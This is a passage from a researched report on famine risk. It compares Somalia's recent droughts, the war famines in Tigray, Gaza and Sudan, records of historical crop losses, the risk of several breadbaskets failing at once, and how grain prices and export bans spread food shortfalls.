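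Al-Shabaab expelled the World Food Programme in 2010 and another 16 aid organisations in 2011, and it restricted people's movement, according to Global Issues' *Another Somalian Famine* (2017). Donors also held back. The US had listed al-Shabaab as a terrorist group, and Charity & Security Network points out that this created legal problems for charities working in the areas it held. FEWS NET and a UN analysis unit in Somalia issued 16 special warnings starting in August 2010, but the UN declared famine only in July 2011, and most of the aid came after that.

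By then people had been dying in unusual numbers for nine months. Checchi and Robinson (2013), in *Mortality among populations of southern and central Somalia*, combined about 200 household surveys with a statistical model and estimated 258,000 excess deaths between October 2010 and April 2012. That was 4.6% of the population, and about half of the dead were children under five. The estimate depends on the death rate assumed for a normal year, which is always high there. Two other baselines, in which the researchers had less confidence, widen the range of estimates to 143,000–273,000.

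In late 2016 the rains failed again. FEWS NET (2017) reported that large areas received less than 40% of normal rainfall, and the Norwegian Refugee Council (2017) found vegetation in many parts of the Horn in worse condition than in 2010–11. Al-Shabaab still controlled many rural areas, and Crisis Group blamed violence, checkpoints and bureaucracy for keeping aid out. But al-Shabaab had lost Mogadishu and much other territory, and drought displaced well over a million people between 2016 and 2018, many of them to towns where agencies could help. Aid also came earlier than in 2010–11. In 2017 a day's wage mostly still bought over 20,000 kcal of cereal, twice the danger level.

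The third drought brought five poor harvests in a row between 2020 and 2023, while food prices rose. Forecasters expected 39% of Somalis to be in IPC Phase 3 or worse by mid-2023. Ouchtar, Ali and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Drought-attributable mortality in Somalia, 2015–2024* that this drought and the one before it caused similar numbers of deaths.

| | 2010–12 | 2017–19 | 2022–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
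| Rain and harvests | Driest period in 60 years; poorest harvests since 1992–93 | Late-2016 rain below 40% of normal in large areas; widespread crop failure | Five poor harvests in a row |
| Food prices | Sorghum up 240% in a year in Bay | Wages kept most of their buying power | Rising |
| Al-Shabaab | Held most of the south, expelled aid agencies | Held less territory, still obstructed aid | Still held much of the rural south |
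| Aid | Low until famine was declared | Earlier and wider | Large, mostly from 2022 |
| Excess deaths | 258,000 (143,000–273,000) in 19 months | 79,600 (8,200–129,600) in 30 months | 71,100 (28,200–125,100) in 30 months |
| Share of population | 4.6% of the south and centre | about 0.5% of the country | about 0.4% of the country |

Rainfall alone cannot explain these death tolls, since the drought of 2016–17 was about as severe as the first in many places. The clearest differences in 2011 were that aid was late or blocked and that labourers could not afford food prices. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the 2010 drought began soon after another in 2007–08, before families had rebuilt their herds and savings. Grain was also expensive on the world market in 2010–11 and cheap in 2017, which matters to a country that imports most of its food. But world prices cannot be the whole explanation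 either, since grain was expensive again in 2022, when far fewer people died.

The later death tolls are also less certain than they appear. Warsame and colleagues, using an earlier version of the method, put the 2017–18 toll at 44,700, with scenarios from 19,400 to 163,800. Ouchtar and colleagues' figure for 2022–24 rises to 104,700 if 2020–21 is used as the normal period instead of 2015–16. Their surveys missed some densely populated parts of the south, and they lacked good records of who received food or cash, so they could not measure how many deaths aid prevented.

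Their regional figures suggest the improvement was uneven. In Lower Shabelle, which lost 96,200 people in 2010–12, they estimate about 8,000 excess deaths in 2022–24. In Bay, Somalia's main sorghum region, the toll fell only from 20,700 to about 17,000. Imports and aid seem to have helped people there much less, and another failed harvest would still be dangerous.

### Somalia's famine warnings in 2026

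Bay was again at the centre of the crisis in 2026. The rains failed across most of the country in late 2025 and were poor again the following spring. By May, red sorghum in Baidoa, the region's main town, cost more than twice its five-year average. In nearby Burhakaba district, more than 37% of young children were acutely malnourished, according to Citizen Digital's *Parts of Somalia face famine risk for first time since 2022*. IPC analysts warned of famine there if the rains failed, prices rose sharply and aid fell short.

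Aid fell short, reaching about 322,000 people in April, half as many as in March, when about 6 million were in Phase 3 or worse. The number of displaced people receiving help dropped from 363,000 in December to 86,000 in April, which FEWS NET attributes to lack of money, not blocked access. Famine still did not follow, because the July harvest, though well below average, left families with some grain.

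The danger then shifted from drought to flood. El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, tends to bring heavy rain to Somalia late in the year. IPC's *A new risk of Famine arises* (2026), published in September, projected that nearly 26,000 displaced people around Baidoa would be in Phase 5 and warned of famine if the flooding was severe. ICRC's *Baidoa communities bear the cost of renewed fighting as El Niño looms* (2026) reported that fighting near the town had also driven more than 18,000 people from their homes. In November, IPC analysts withdrew the famine warning because the worst floods had not come. Baidoa's displaced people were still in Phase 4, and 5.3 million Somalis were in Phase 3 or worse, according to IPC's *Millions face high levels of acute food insecurity and malnutrition* (2026).

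The risk receded mainly because of the weather, while aid was scarce and the war went on. When aid reaches only about one in twenty people who need it, a single rainy season can decide whether there is a famine, even though money could prevent it.

### Tigray, Gaza and Sudan

Other recent famines had little to do with the weather. In Tigray, Gaza and Sudan, armed forces stopped food from reaching people or destroyed their means of getting it. War does not always lead to famine, however, and the World Peace Foundation notes that the war in Ukraine has not caused mass starvation.

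War broke out in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, in November 2020. Ethiopian, Eritrean and allied forces looted grain, killed plough oxen and stopped farmers from planting. After rebels retook most of the region in mid-2021, the federal government cut off banking, fuel and electricity and let in only a fraction of the aid needed. No aid convoys arrived by road from mid-December 2021 until the start of April 2022. IPC analysts estimated in June 2021 that 353,000 people were in Phase 5. The Ethiopian government rejected the finding, analysts lost access for further surveys, and no one officially declared famine. Researchers at Ghent University estimated 162,000 to 378,000 civilian deaths from killings, hunger and lack of medical care combined. The war ended in November 2022, but the following year the United States and the World Food Programme suspended food aid for months after discovering large-scale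 theft.

Gaza imported most of its food even before the war that began in October 2023. Israel blocked all supplies from early March to mid-May 2025 and restricted them afterwards. In July 2025, the World Food Programme had enough food in the region, or on its way there, to feed Gaza's 2.1 million people for almost three months. The fighting had also made nearly all of Gaza's farmland unusable, but that land could never have fed such a dense population. Gaza is one of the clearest cases of a famine in which access to food was the binding constraint.

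In August 2025 the IPC found famine "with reasonable evidence" in Gaza Governorate, the area around Gaza City. Surveyors could not weigh and measure enough children, so they measured upper arms, for which the famine threshold is 15% of children acutely malnourished instead of 30%. Deaths were harder to establish. For an area of about a million people, the IPC's threshold is roughly 200 deaths a day, far more than the recorded deaths from hunger and disease, but analysts judged that the health system was missing many deaths. Israel rejected both the finding and the methods. By the ceasefire in October 2025, Gaza's health ministry had recorded more than 450 deaths from malnutrition. That count is a minimum because it omits most deaths from disease among people weakened by hunger. There is no reliable estimate of the full toll.

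Sudan's army and a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces, have been at war since April 2023. Both have obstructed aid, and the paramilitaries besieged El Fasher for about 18 months before capturing it in October 2025. In mid-2024, the IPC found famine in Zamzam, a camp for displaced people near the city. It later found famine in other camps, the Nuba Mountains, El Fasher and Kadugli. Sudan's government rejected the findings and stopped cooperating with the IPC.

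Sudan's recent harvests make it unusually easy to distinguish the effects of food production from those of access to food. UN crop assessors estimated the 2023 cereal harvest at 4.1 million tonnes, 46% below the year before, because fighting had driven farmers off their land. In 2024 the harvest recovered to about 6.7 million tonnes, slightly above the pre-war average, yet famine spread to new places in 2025. Much of the grain grew in the safer east, while people starved in the besieged west and south.

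Estimates of deaths in Sudan vary widely. Researchers at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine estimated 61,000 deaths from all causes in Khartoum state alone in the first 14 months of the war, 26,000 of them violent. In early 2024 the Dutch think tank Clingendael projected about 2.5 million hunger deaths by that September, a figure no later count supports. In mid-2026, 19.5 million people, or 41% of the population, were acutely food-insecure (Onmanorama, 2026).

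### El Niño and the hunger hotspots

FAO and the World Food Programme publish a list twice a year of the places where they expect acute hunger to get much worse. FAO's *El Niño adds new hunger hotspots* (27 November 2026) describes the latest list, which covers December 2026 to May 2027 and has 16 hotspots, up from 13 in June. El Niño is a major driver in three of the four new ones: southern Africa, the Central American Dry Corridor and north-eastern Uganda. The fourth, Chad, is suffering from the effects of Sudan's war. *UN warns famine risks rising as hunger hotspots increase* (Schoenthaler, 2026) quotes an FAO official who expects a "very, very strong" El Niño.

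Armed conflict is a main driver in 12 of the 16 hotspots, including all five of highest concern (Sudan, South Sudan, Somalia, Yemen and parts of Nigeria). A year earlier, WFP listed conflict as the primary driver in 14 of 16. These counts are based on expert judgement, and most hotspots never reach famine, so they are a more reliable guide to where hunger is rising than to what kills people.

Funding for food and nutrition aid in the five places of highest concern fell by 62%, from $5.1 billion in 2022 to $2.0 billion in 2025. Somalia's experience in 2017 and 2022 suggests that early, large-scale aid can keep a severe drought from becoming a famine, so the cuts probably make droughts deadlier. The cuts also reduce the money for surveys, so analysts could miss a famine or confirm it late.

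Southern Africa and Central America may soon show how deadly drought is without a major war. In Central America's Dry Corridor, the first crop season of 2026 was the driest in four decades, and farmers in many areas lost over 75% of their crops. FAO expects 3.2 million people in Guatemala to be acutely food-insecure by early 2027. By March, it expects the same of as many as 1.8 million Mozambicans, 2.6 million Malawians and 3 million Zimbabweans.

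An El Niño drought in early 2024 cut the maize harvest by more than half in Zambia and by about 70% in Zimbabwe, but neither country had a famine. If similar losses in 2027 also pass without famine, despite much less foreign aid, that will strengthen the view that trade, government relief and peace can make up for a very large loss of production. A great famine in Malawi or Zimbabwe would count heavily against the claim that drought alone no longer causes great famines.

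The test has some limits. Southern African farmers harvest most of their maize from April to June, so the hungriest months after a failed 2027 crop would come in early 2028. An insurgency continues in northern Mozambique, so the country is not a clear case of peace. Guatemala can import maize, so local losses of 75% are a better indicator of whether poor farming families can afford food than of national supply. A moderate rise in deaths could go unnoticed without good surveys.

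### Whether climate shocks cause wars

If drought makes war more likely, climate is a partial cause of some famines that researchers attribute to war. In *Quantifying the Influence of Climate on Human Conflict* (2013), Solomon Hsiang, Marshall Burke and Edward Miguel combined 60 studies, most of which compared the same place in different years. For each standard deviation (a typical year-to-year swing for that place) of warming or more extreme rainfall, violence between individuals rose by 4% and conflict between groups by 14%. In a 2015 update, they found that higher temperatures had the largest effect, raising group conflict by 11% per standard deviation.

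A rough calculation suggests that a 14% rise in the number of wars would add about one great famine every 30 years. It assumes that 50 poor countries each have a 5% chance of a new war every year, which gives 25 new wars a decade, and that one in ten leads to a great famine, as the World Peace Foundation finds for wars since 1950. That makes 2.5 war famines a decade before the rise. If warming reached three standard deviations and the effect grew in proportion, it would add about one famine a decade. The weakest step is applying the 14% to wars, because the studies of group conflict also cover riots and other smaller clashes.

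In *One effect to rule them all?* (2014), Halvard Buhaug and colleagues argued that a closely related analysis by Hsiang and Burke selected studies in a way that favoured a strong result and averaged findings about very different kinds of violence. When they corrected for some of these problems, the evidence was mixed and inconclusive. Courtland Adams and colleagues (2018) added that researchers tend to study places that are already violent, which may make the link between climate and violence look stronger and more general than it is.

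Burke and Buhaug later took part in an expert assessment led by Katharine Mach, *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict* (2019). The 11 experts estimated that climate had influenced between 3% and 20% of armed conflict risk within countries over the past century. They agreed that low development, weak states, inequality between groups and recent violence mattered much more. They estimated a 13% chance that climate would substantially increase the risk of conflict with 2°C of warming, and a 26% chance with 4°C.

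Research on particular groups has found clearer effects. Nina von Uexkull and colleagues (2016) found that drought had little effect on conflict in general, but made fighting last longer among politically excluded farming groups in very poor countries. Eoin McGuirk and Nathan Nunn found that when drought hits the lands of African herders, they move onto farmland before the harvest, and fighting breaks out there.

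Jean-François Maystadt and Olivier Ecker (2014) estimated that a drought one standard deviation longer and more intense than usual raised the likelihood of conflict in Somalia by 62%. They attribute this to herders having to sell animals in a falling market, which makes joining an armed group pay better by comparison. FEWS NET reported in 2026 that drought was increasing recruitment by armed groups and intensifying clan fighting over resources. But Ouchtar and colleagues found that the number of security incidents in Somalia stayed broadly stable from 2015 to 2024, through two severe droughts.

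The evidence that war makes drought deadlier is stronger. Warsame and colleagues found death rates 60% higher in the Somali districts and months with the most fighting than in those with the least, after adjusting for malnutrition and measles. Malnutrition and measles also rise during war, so the full effect could be larger.

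## How large a crop loss the climate can cause

The size of a crop loss determines how much food has to come from elsewhere, though war and a lack of aid can turn a modest drought into a famine. Some countries have lost most of their harvest in a single year, but the world has not lost more than about 5.5% in any year since 1961, mainly because bad harvests in some regions have coincided with better ones in others.

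### Crop losses since 1961

Jehn, Mulhall and colleagues (2026) compiled the fullest record of national losses in *The largest crop production shocks*. They took FAO's figures for 197 countries from 1961 to 2023, converted the main crops into calories and added them up. They included animal feed, because people can eat most of it in an emergency. They estimated each year's normal harvest by fitting a smooth curve through the 15 years centred on it. A shock is the percentage by which a harvest fell below normal, counted only if the harvest was also smaller than the previous year's.

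This method understates losses because bad years pull down the curve they are measured against. With the kind of 15-year curve it uses, a single harvest 10% below normal appears as a loss of about 8.6%. Three such harvests in a row appear as losses of only about 6% each, and the method would not count the second and third if they were no smaller than the first. The record is therefore a better guide to one-year shocks than to runs of failed harvests, which caused the worst famines in history.

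In its worst year, the average country's harvest was 29% below trend. Botswana's was 80% below, and Zimbabwe's was 70% below in 1992. Losses are largest in southern Africa, where farmers depend on maize, which is about twice as sensitive to drought as wheat. Countries in Asia and central Europe typically lost only 5–15% in their worst year. China's worst loss looks smaller than it was because most of the data begin just after its harvests collapsed in 1959–61.

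Jehn and colleagues then looked for a documented crisis in each country's worst year or the year before, and assigned each loss one main cause. Extreme weather, usually drought, was the most common. It explained about 25% of the worst years that fell in the 1960s and 50–60% of those in the 2000s and 2010s. Losses attributed to weather averaged 32%, compared with 27% for conflict and 21% for economic crises. The causes are less certain than the sizes of the losses, because searching two years of a country's history will often turn up a crisis, whether or not it caused the loss.

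A country's largest crop loss is a poor guide to whether it had a famine. Zimbabwe imported maize in 1992 and avoided famine. South Sudan's worst harvest, in 2017, was only 8.3% below trend, but famine struck part of the country that year because the warring parties withheld aid.

Crop losses are proportionally smaller over larger areas. Countries had about 2,800 shocks of more than 5% over the 63 years, or about 44 a year. Continents had 51 shocks of that size, and a year with at least one occurred every 1.8 years on average. The world total fell 3% or more below trend in about one year in ten, and more than 5% below trend only once, in 1988.

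Drought in the United States explains nearly all of the 1988 loss. The country grew about 20% of the world's crop calories, and its output fell by 29%. That by itself would cut the world total by almost 6%, so the rest of the world must have had a roughly normal year. The worst year for the United States was 1983, when the government was also paying farmers to leave land idle. The world loss that year was below 5%, presumably because other regions offset more of the US loss.

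Today's food system could make up for another crop loss like the one in 1988 by using grain stores and animal feed, although many poor households might not be able to afford the food.

### Why losses usually cancel, and when they may not

Suppose six regions each grow a sixth of the world's crops, and each region's harvest typically strays 8% from its trend. If the regions vary independently, the world total typically strays by only 8% ÷ √6, or 3.3%. If each pair of regions has a correlation of r, the typical deviation becomes

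8% × √[(1 + 5r) ÷ 6].

Even a modest correlation of 0.3 between regions raises the standard deviation of world production to 5.2%. If the deviations follow a bell curve, a 10% world loss then happens about once in 40 years, compared with once in 900 years when the regions are independent.

To measure how closely harvests are linked, Jehn and colleagues compared each country's deviations from trend with those of the rest of the world. Harvests in Europe, China and India, and more weakly in the United States, tend to rise and fall with the world total, while those in most of Africa, Central Asia and parts of the Middle East tend to move against it. This steadies the world total, but most of these places grow too little to replace a failed harvest in a major producer. Brazil could make up for more of the loss, but its harvests moved with the world's from 2003 to 2023, though they moved against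 them over the whole period.

El Niño is one reason harvests fail together in distant places, because it often brings drought to southern Africa, South-East Asia, Australia and India within about a year. It also tends to bring extra rain to Argentina and the southern United States, which helps some harvests. In 2026 drought ruined many harvests in Central America, but FAO still expected the world cereal harvest to be close to its record.

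The jet stream can contribute to poor harvests in several parts of the northern mid-latitudes at once. This band of fast, high-altitude wind sometimes bends into large waves that stay in place for a week or more, leaving some regions hot and dry and others cool and wet. *Risks of synchronized low yields are underestimated* (Kornhuber, Lesk and colleagues, 2023) examined wheat and maize yields from 1960 to 2014. In 15 summers, a pattern of seven waves around the globe became unusually strong more than once. North America and Western Europe both had below-trend yields in six of those years, compared with five of the 20 years without a strong seven-wave event. A double shortfall was therefore 1.6 times as likely in the years with repeated strong waves (40% compared with 25%).

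These are small samples, and with two fewer double shortfalls the effect would nearly disappear. The shortfalls also include any yield below trend, however slight, so the finding is about mediocre harvests rather than disasters. However, the same team found that climate models, though they simulate the waves well, underestimate the heat and drought they bring. Yields in the affected regions were 2–3% lower on average in years with repeated seven-wave events, while the models showed almost no loss. Kornhuber and colleagues found no trend in the number of these events, so any growing danger comes mainly from hotter weather during them.

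Good harvests elsewhere also offset less of a loss when a few places grow most of the food. Zhu, Rulli and Zhou (2026) report in *Import dependence and per capita production are main determinants* that a small group of economies grows 80% of the world's wheat, rice, maize and soybeans. They note that Russia's wheat harvest fell by 34% in 2010 and the US maize harvest by 13% in 2012.

### The odds of several breadbaskets failing together

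A breadbasket is a region that grows a large share of the world's staple crops, and researchers call serious losses in several of them in one year a multiple breadbasket failure. In *Changing risks of simultaneous global breadbasket failure*, Gaupp, Hall and colleagues (2020) studied only the main growing areas of nine large producers, which in 2012 supplied 73% of the world's soybeans, 56% each of its wheat and maize, and 38% of its rice. For each breadbasket, they identified the weather that went with the worst quarter of its harvests, such as too many days above 30°C. They then calculated the yearly chance that every breadbasket for a crop would have such weather at once.

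| Crop | 1967–1990 | 1991–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Maize | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Soybeans | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| Rice | 21.2% | 11.8% |

The risk for rice fell mainly because sunlight became more favourable. It rose for the other crops because harmful weather became more common within regions. Gaupp and colleagues found no significant change in how closely weather was linked between regions.

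These figures measure how widespread bad weather was more than how large the loss was. The thresholds mark only a poor year, and in an average year after 1990 the weather passed them in four wheat breadbaskets. If every breadbasket for all four crops only just reached its threshold, the loss would be at least 58 million tonnes. In 1988 the world lost about 56 million tonnes of maize alone.

*Observed trends in multiple breadbasket yield shocks* compares yields instead of weather and reports that shocks in several breadbaskets at once were less frequent in 1991–2020 than in 1961–90. The weather caused a larger share of the remaining shocks because other risks had fallen faster. Shocks could have become less frequent while the weather was getting worse if irrigation, fertiliser and better varieties protected crops. Yields are the better evidence of past risk, but that protection may not hold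 in weather that farmers have never faced.

Some projections are much more alarming. *Increasing risks of crop failure and water scarcity in global breadbaskets* projects that crop failures will be up to 4.5 times likelier by 2030 and up to 25 times likelier by 2050. There is little sign so far of a rise on that scale. Jehn and colleagues found that surprisingly few countries had their worst year in 2020–23, and the 2025 cereal harvest was the largest on record. This doesn't refute the projection, which gives upper limits for individual crops, and Jehn and colleagues' data stop before the 2024 southern African drought.

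Li, Zscheischler and Bevacqua (2026), in *Global record-shattering breadbasket droughts emerge from moderately extreme regional events*, simulated soil moisture in the six main maize regions. They call a drought "record-shattering" when the share of maize land it covers exceeds the previous record by at least 5%. They estimate a 52% chance of at least one such drought between 2026 and 2099 if emissions roughly follow current policies (32–80% across climate models), and a 60% chance if emissions are high. Long-term drying in Brazil, Europe and the United States drives most of the risk. In 73% of the simulated cases under current policies, moderate droughts in several regions combined to produce the record-shattering drought, and no single region had one of its own.

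A record area of dry soil does not necessarily mean a record crop loss. Li and colleagues count soil as in drought during its driest fifth of years, and they do not model yields. Irrigation and extra carbon dioxide, which helps many crops grow, could reduce the losses, while heat could increase them.

Climate models also differ on how much drier the breadbaskets will become. *Moderate global warming does not rule out extreme global climate outcomes* (Bevacqua, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) defines drought as conditions that breadbaskets had in 20% of years before industrialisation. At 2°C of warming, that share rises to more than 70% in some models and does not change in others. Ten of the 42 models project far more drought at 2°C than the average model does at 4°C. Because the projections differ so widely, any single estimate of the chance of a multiple breadbasket failure deserves little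 confidence.

### Slow losses from warming

Warming also lowers the trend itself, which a measure of deviations from trend cannot show. In a 2025 *Nature* study, summarised in Stanford's *Climate change cuts global crop yields, even when farmers adapt*, Andrew Hultgren, Solomon Hsiang and colleagues estimate that each degree Celsius of warming will reduce the world's capacity to produce food by 120 kcal per person per day, or 4.4% of current consumption, after allowing for farmers' adaptation. They expect adaptation to offset only about a third of the losses in 2100 if emissions keep rising.

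The food supply per person grew by nearly 200 kcal between 2010 and 2023, or about 15 kcal a year. A degree of warming would cancel about eight years of growth at that rate. The world is warming by roughly a quarter of a degree per decade, so a degree takes about 40 years, and the yearly losses would offset about a fifth of the recent yearly gains.

Larger warming could do more harm. *Climate change is eating into our food supply*, published by Cosmos, reports the same study's estimate that global yields could fall 24% by 2100 if emissions rise unchecked. *Staple crops yields face 'substantial losses' in warming world* (Viglione, 2025) gives a loss of more than 11% with moderate warming. These losses are relative to a future without further warming, not to today's yields. If yields would otherwise grow by 1% a year, they would roughly double by 2100, and a 24% loss would leave them about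 60% above today's. If they would otherwise grow by only 0.5% a year, the same loss would leave them about 10% above today's, which is less than expected population growth. Cereal yields have grown by nearly 2% a year on average since 1961, but the recent slowdown in farm productivity makes the 0.5% case more plausible.

By 2100, yields could fall by an average of 41% in the wealthiest regions and 28% in the poorest, according to Stanford (2025). Losses in rich breadbaskets would reduce the grain available for export, while losses in poor regions would leave less food for families who live on the cassava or maize they grow. Rice yields have about an even chance of rising, because rice benefits from warmer nights.

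Earlier crop models also project the largest losses for maize. In *A global dataset for the projected impacts of climate change*, the median loss per degree of warming without adaptation is 7.1% for maize, 4.0% for soybeans, 3.7% for wheat and 2.3% for rice. A quarter of the maize simulations show losses above 18% per degree, and another quarter show losses of about 1% or less.

Some of this damage has probably already happened. In *Climate change has likely already affected global food production* (2019), Ray, West and colleagues used weather and harvest data from about 20,000 districts to estimate that climate change had cut the calories from ten major crops by about 1%. Ariel Ortiz-Bobea and colleagues estimated in 2021 that it had left farm productivity 21% lower than it would otherwise have been. The second figure is much larger partly because it measures output per unit of land, labour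 and other inputs, and farmers who become less productive can keep up their harvests by using more inputs.

Slow losses give farmers and governments time to respond, but they leave less spare food when a shock comes. Africa's average food supply is only about 450 kcal per person a day above need, so a loss of 120 kcal would cut that surplus by about a quarter.

### Tambora and the Second World War

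The data since 1961 include no large war between major powers and no very large volcanic eruption. The 1815 eruption of Mount Tambora, in what is now Indonesia, put particles into the upper atmosphere that cooled much of the world. ALLFED, a non-profit that studies food supply in global catastrophes and employs several of Jehn's co-authors, describes food shortages across Asia, Europe and North America and three years of disrupted monsoons. Nobody knows how much the world harvest fell, because too few yield records survive.

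An eruption like Tambora's can cool several continents for more than a year, so good harvests in some regions offset less of the losses in others than usual. ALLFED puts the chance of an eruption at least that large at about one in six per century. A nuclear war could cause much greater cooling.

Estimates of the fall in the world's food supply per person during the Second World War range from 5% to 12%. Many European countries lost 20–40% of their production. Fighting, blockade and shortages of labour and fertiliser caused most of these losses. The world figure is not directly comparable with the 5.5% of 1988, because it covers several years and reflects population growth as well as smaller harvests. The famines of those years were among the deadliest on record, so a moderate fall in the world average can coincide with a very large number of deaths.

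### How rare a 10% world loss is

ALLFED cites a UK government study that estimates an 80% chance of extreme weather causing a 10% world food shortfall this century. Spread evenly over 100 years, that is about 1.6% a year. At that rate, the chance of no such shortfall between 1961 and 2023 would be more than one in three, so the absence of one in the record does not rule out the estimate.

The record of smaller losses suggests a much lower risk than the 80% estimate. The yearly chance is about 10% for a loss of at least 3% and about 1.6% for a loss above 5%. If the chance continues to fall as a power of the loss, a 10% loss would happen about once in 800 years. If it falls exponentially, a 10% loss would happen about once in 6,000 years. Both figures depend heavily on the single case of 1988 and assume an unchanged climate. The 80% estimate is plausible only if warming makes widespread failures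 far more common than they have been.

| Loss | Area | How often | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 5% in a year | Country | About 44 cases a year | South Sudan, 2017 (8.3%) |
| About 29% in a year | Country | The average country's worst year since 1961 | Far exceeded in Zimbabwe, 1992 (70%) |
| 5% or more in a year | Continent | At least one case every 1.8 years on average | 51 cases in 63 years |
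| 3% or more in a year | World | About one year in ten | |
| More than 5% in a year | World | Once in 63 years | 1988 (about 5.5%) |
| 5–12% less food per person over several years | World | Once since 1939 | Second World War |
| 10% or more in a year | World | Never since 1961; unknown before | Possibly after Tambora |

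## How a crop loss becomes hunger through prices and export bans

Grain stores and grain now fed to animals could cover a world crop loss as large as the one in 1988, yet grain prices have doubled after much smaller losses. Rising prices spread the effects of a failed harvest to people far away and do the most harm to those who spend most of their income on food.

### Why a small shortfall moves prices so much

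People buy nearly as much food when it is expensive as when it is cheap. Economists measure this with an elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity people buy or sell when the price rises by 1%. Roberts and Schlenker (2010), in *Identifying Supply and Demand Elasticities of Agricultural Commodities*, estimated elasticities for maize, wheat, rice and soybeans, which make up about three-quarters of the calories in world food production. They used year-to-year swings in yields, which come mostly from the weather. A bad harvest raises the price without changing how much people want to eat, so it shows how much less they buy when the price rises. It also runs down stocks, which raises the price farmers expect the next year, so it shows how much more they grow in response.

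One study estimated the price elasticity of demand at −0.05 to −0.08 and that of supply at 0.08 to 0.13. At a demand elasticity of −0.05, a 10% price rise cuts consumption by only 0.5%. Farmers respond mainly by planting more land, so the extra food arrives a season later.

These figures give a rough formula for the price:

price rise (%) ≈ (L − R) / (d + s)

L is the crop loss as a percentage of a year's use, and R is the amount that owners release from storage, in the same units. The elasticities of demand and supply are d and s, both written as positive numbers. *Identifying Agricultural Demand and Supply Elasticities* (Berry, Roberts and Schlenker, 2012) used a less restrictive method and again found d to be about 0.05 and s about 0.11. In the months after a harvest fails, hardly anyone can grow more, so s is close to zero. The table applies the formula to a 5% loss.

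| Released from storage | Shortfall left uncovered | Price rise before farmers can respond | Price rise once farmers respond, if the loss persists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 100% | 31% |
| 2% of a year's use | 3% | 60% | 19% |
| 4% of a year's use | 1% | 20% | 6% |

The 100% figure is very uncertain. Estimates of d in the later work run from 0.028 to 0.067, which would put the price rise between 75% and 180%. The formula is also accurate only for small changes. If the elasticity stays at 0.05 however high the price goes, a 5% shortfall nearly triples the price. The formula treats the world as a single market without transport costs or tariffs, so it is a guide to the world price, not local prices.

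Roberts and Schlenker made their estimates to study the US ethanol-blending law, which diverts about 5% of the calories in the four crops. They estimate that this raised food prices by about 30%, or 20% if a third of the calories return to farms as animal feed. Such a law also makes prices rise more in a bad year, because refiners have to buy maize at any price. In the summer of 2012, Berry and colleagues predicted that drought would cut the US maize harvest by 14%, a loss equal to a little less than half the maize needed to meet the ethanol requirement. Relaxing the law could in principle have covered much of that loss, though refiners would still have bought some ethanol to improve their petrol.

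### How storage softens a shock

Grain owners can make money by buying grain when it is cheap and selling it after a bad harvest. This keeps consumption steadier than production and spreads the effect of a bad year over several years. Roberts and Schlenker found that a poor harvest raises the price of grain for delivery a year later by nearly as much as it raises the current price.

People can store food for later years but can't eat next year's harvest early, so when stores run low, consumption has to fall by the whole shortfall. Prices therefore spike most sharply after several bad harvests, when owners have already sold most of their stocks.

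The worst world harvest since 1961 came when stocks were large. After the 1988 drought, US farmers received only about a third more for their maize than the year before. The United States had started the season with stocks equal to roughly half a year's use. Without those stocks, the formula would imply a much larger price rise.

Stocks of the four main crops now equal about 22% of a year's output. Zhu and colleagues assume in their simulations that countries can draw on only a fifth of these stocks in a crisis, or about 4.3% of a year's output. If that is right, the world could cover most of a 5% loss once, and the price would rise by about 14%. If the same loss happened again the next year, almost no usable stocks would be left to cover it, and the price could double. Owners don't know whether the next harvest will fail too, so they usually hold some grain back, which makes prices higher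 in the first year and lower in the second than these estimates.

The assumption of a fifth is a guess, and probably a cautious one for countries with large public reserves. Governments may also release more grain than traders would, as India did in 1979–80. But they usually release it at home, which does little for people in other countries.

### Who eats less when prices rise

When higher prices cut world crop consumption by 2%, the cut is spread unevenly. Suppose poor households use 15% of the world's crops and cut their purchases by 0.25% for each 1% rise in price. Everyone else uses the other 85%, partly as animal feed, and cuts back by only 0.015%. The average elasticity is then about 0.05, as in the published estimates, so a 2% shortfall raises the price by 40%. The poor eat 10% less and everyone else uses 0.6% less, which means the poor make about three-quarters of the total cut.

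Supply and access are both binding constraints, because a small loss of supply causes a large loss of access for people who spend most of their income on food.

Giving poor people money shifts the cut in consumption to others but doesn't remove it. If cash payments let the poor in the example cut back as little as everyone else, the price has to rise by about 133%, not 40%, before total consumption falls by 2%. Everyone then uses 2% less grain, which mostly means less meat and fuel. Poor people who receive no cash are much worse off than if nobody had received it. A small country can give its poor money to buy imported grain with little effect on the world price, but if every country did so, the price would rise steeply.

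When harvests fail across a region, farmers have less of their own food and must buy more at higher prices. In 2007 drought cut Lesotho's maize harvest by 40%, while neighbouring South Africa had below-average harvests for two years in a row. Maize prices in South Africa rose 41% above their 2006 level, according to Martin, Nia and Vos (2025) in *Global Food Security Impacts of Extreme Weather Events*, a paper from the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI). Many small farmers in Lesotho who normally sold maize had to buy it, and a fifth of the population needed emergency aid. South Africa still had maize to sell, but many people in Lesotho could not afford it.

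### How export bans turn a shortfall into a scramble

When world prices rise, governments try to keep food cheap at home. Exporting countries ban or tax exports, and importing countries cut their tariffs or subsidise imports. Each measure can work for the country that takes it. India's restrictions on rice exports in 2022 and 2023 held down prices for Indian consumers. But every measure takes grain off the world market or adds to demand for it, so the world price rises further.

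Martin and Anderson (2011), in *Export Restrictions and Price Insulation During Commodity Price Booms*, compare countries that shield their consumers from rising prices to people in a stadium who stand up to see better and block the view of those behind them. If every country shields its consumers to the same extent, none gains. World consumption still has to fall by the amount of the shortfall, so domestic prices end up as high as they would have been without the shielding, and the world price goes much higher.

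Martin and Anderson think about half of any change in the world price of rice and wheat reaches consumers. At that rate, a 2% shortfall would raise the world price by 80%, instead of the 40% it would rise if the full change reached consumers. Consumers would pay 40% more in either case. If only 15% of the change reached them, the world price would rise 6.7 times as much as it would if they faced the full change. Importing countries would have to pay the higher world price for their grain.

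Only some countries can shield their people from higher prices. If countries that use half the world's grain hold their own prices steady, the rest have to absorb the whole shortfall, and with the same elasticity their prices rise by 80%. Countries without exports to ban or money for subsidies, including many of the poorest importers, are likely to be in that second group.

Export bans have the largest effect on crops that countries trade little. *International crop trade networks* (Burkholz and Schweitzer, 2019) reports that only about 4% of the rice crop crossed a border in 2013, compared with about a third of the soybean crop. If exporters withhold another 1% of the world's rice, trade falls by about a quarter, even though the world has as much rice as before.

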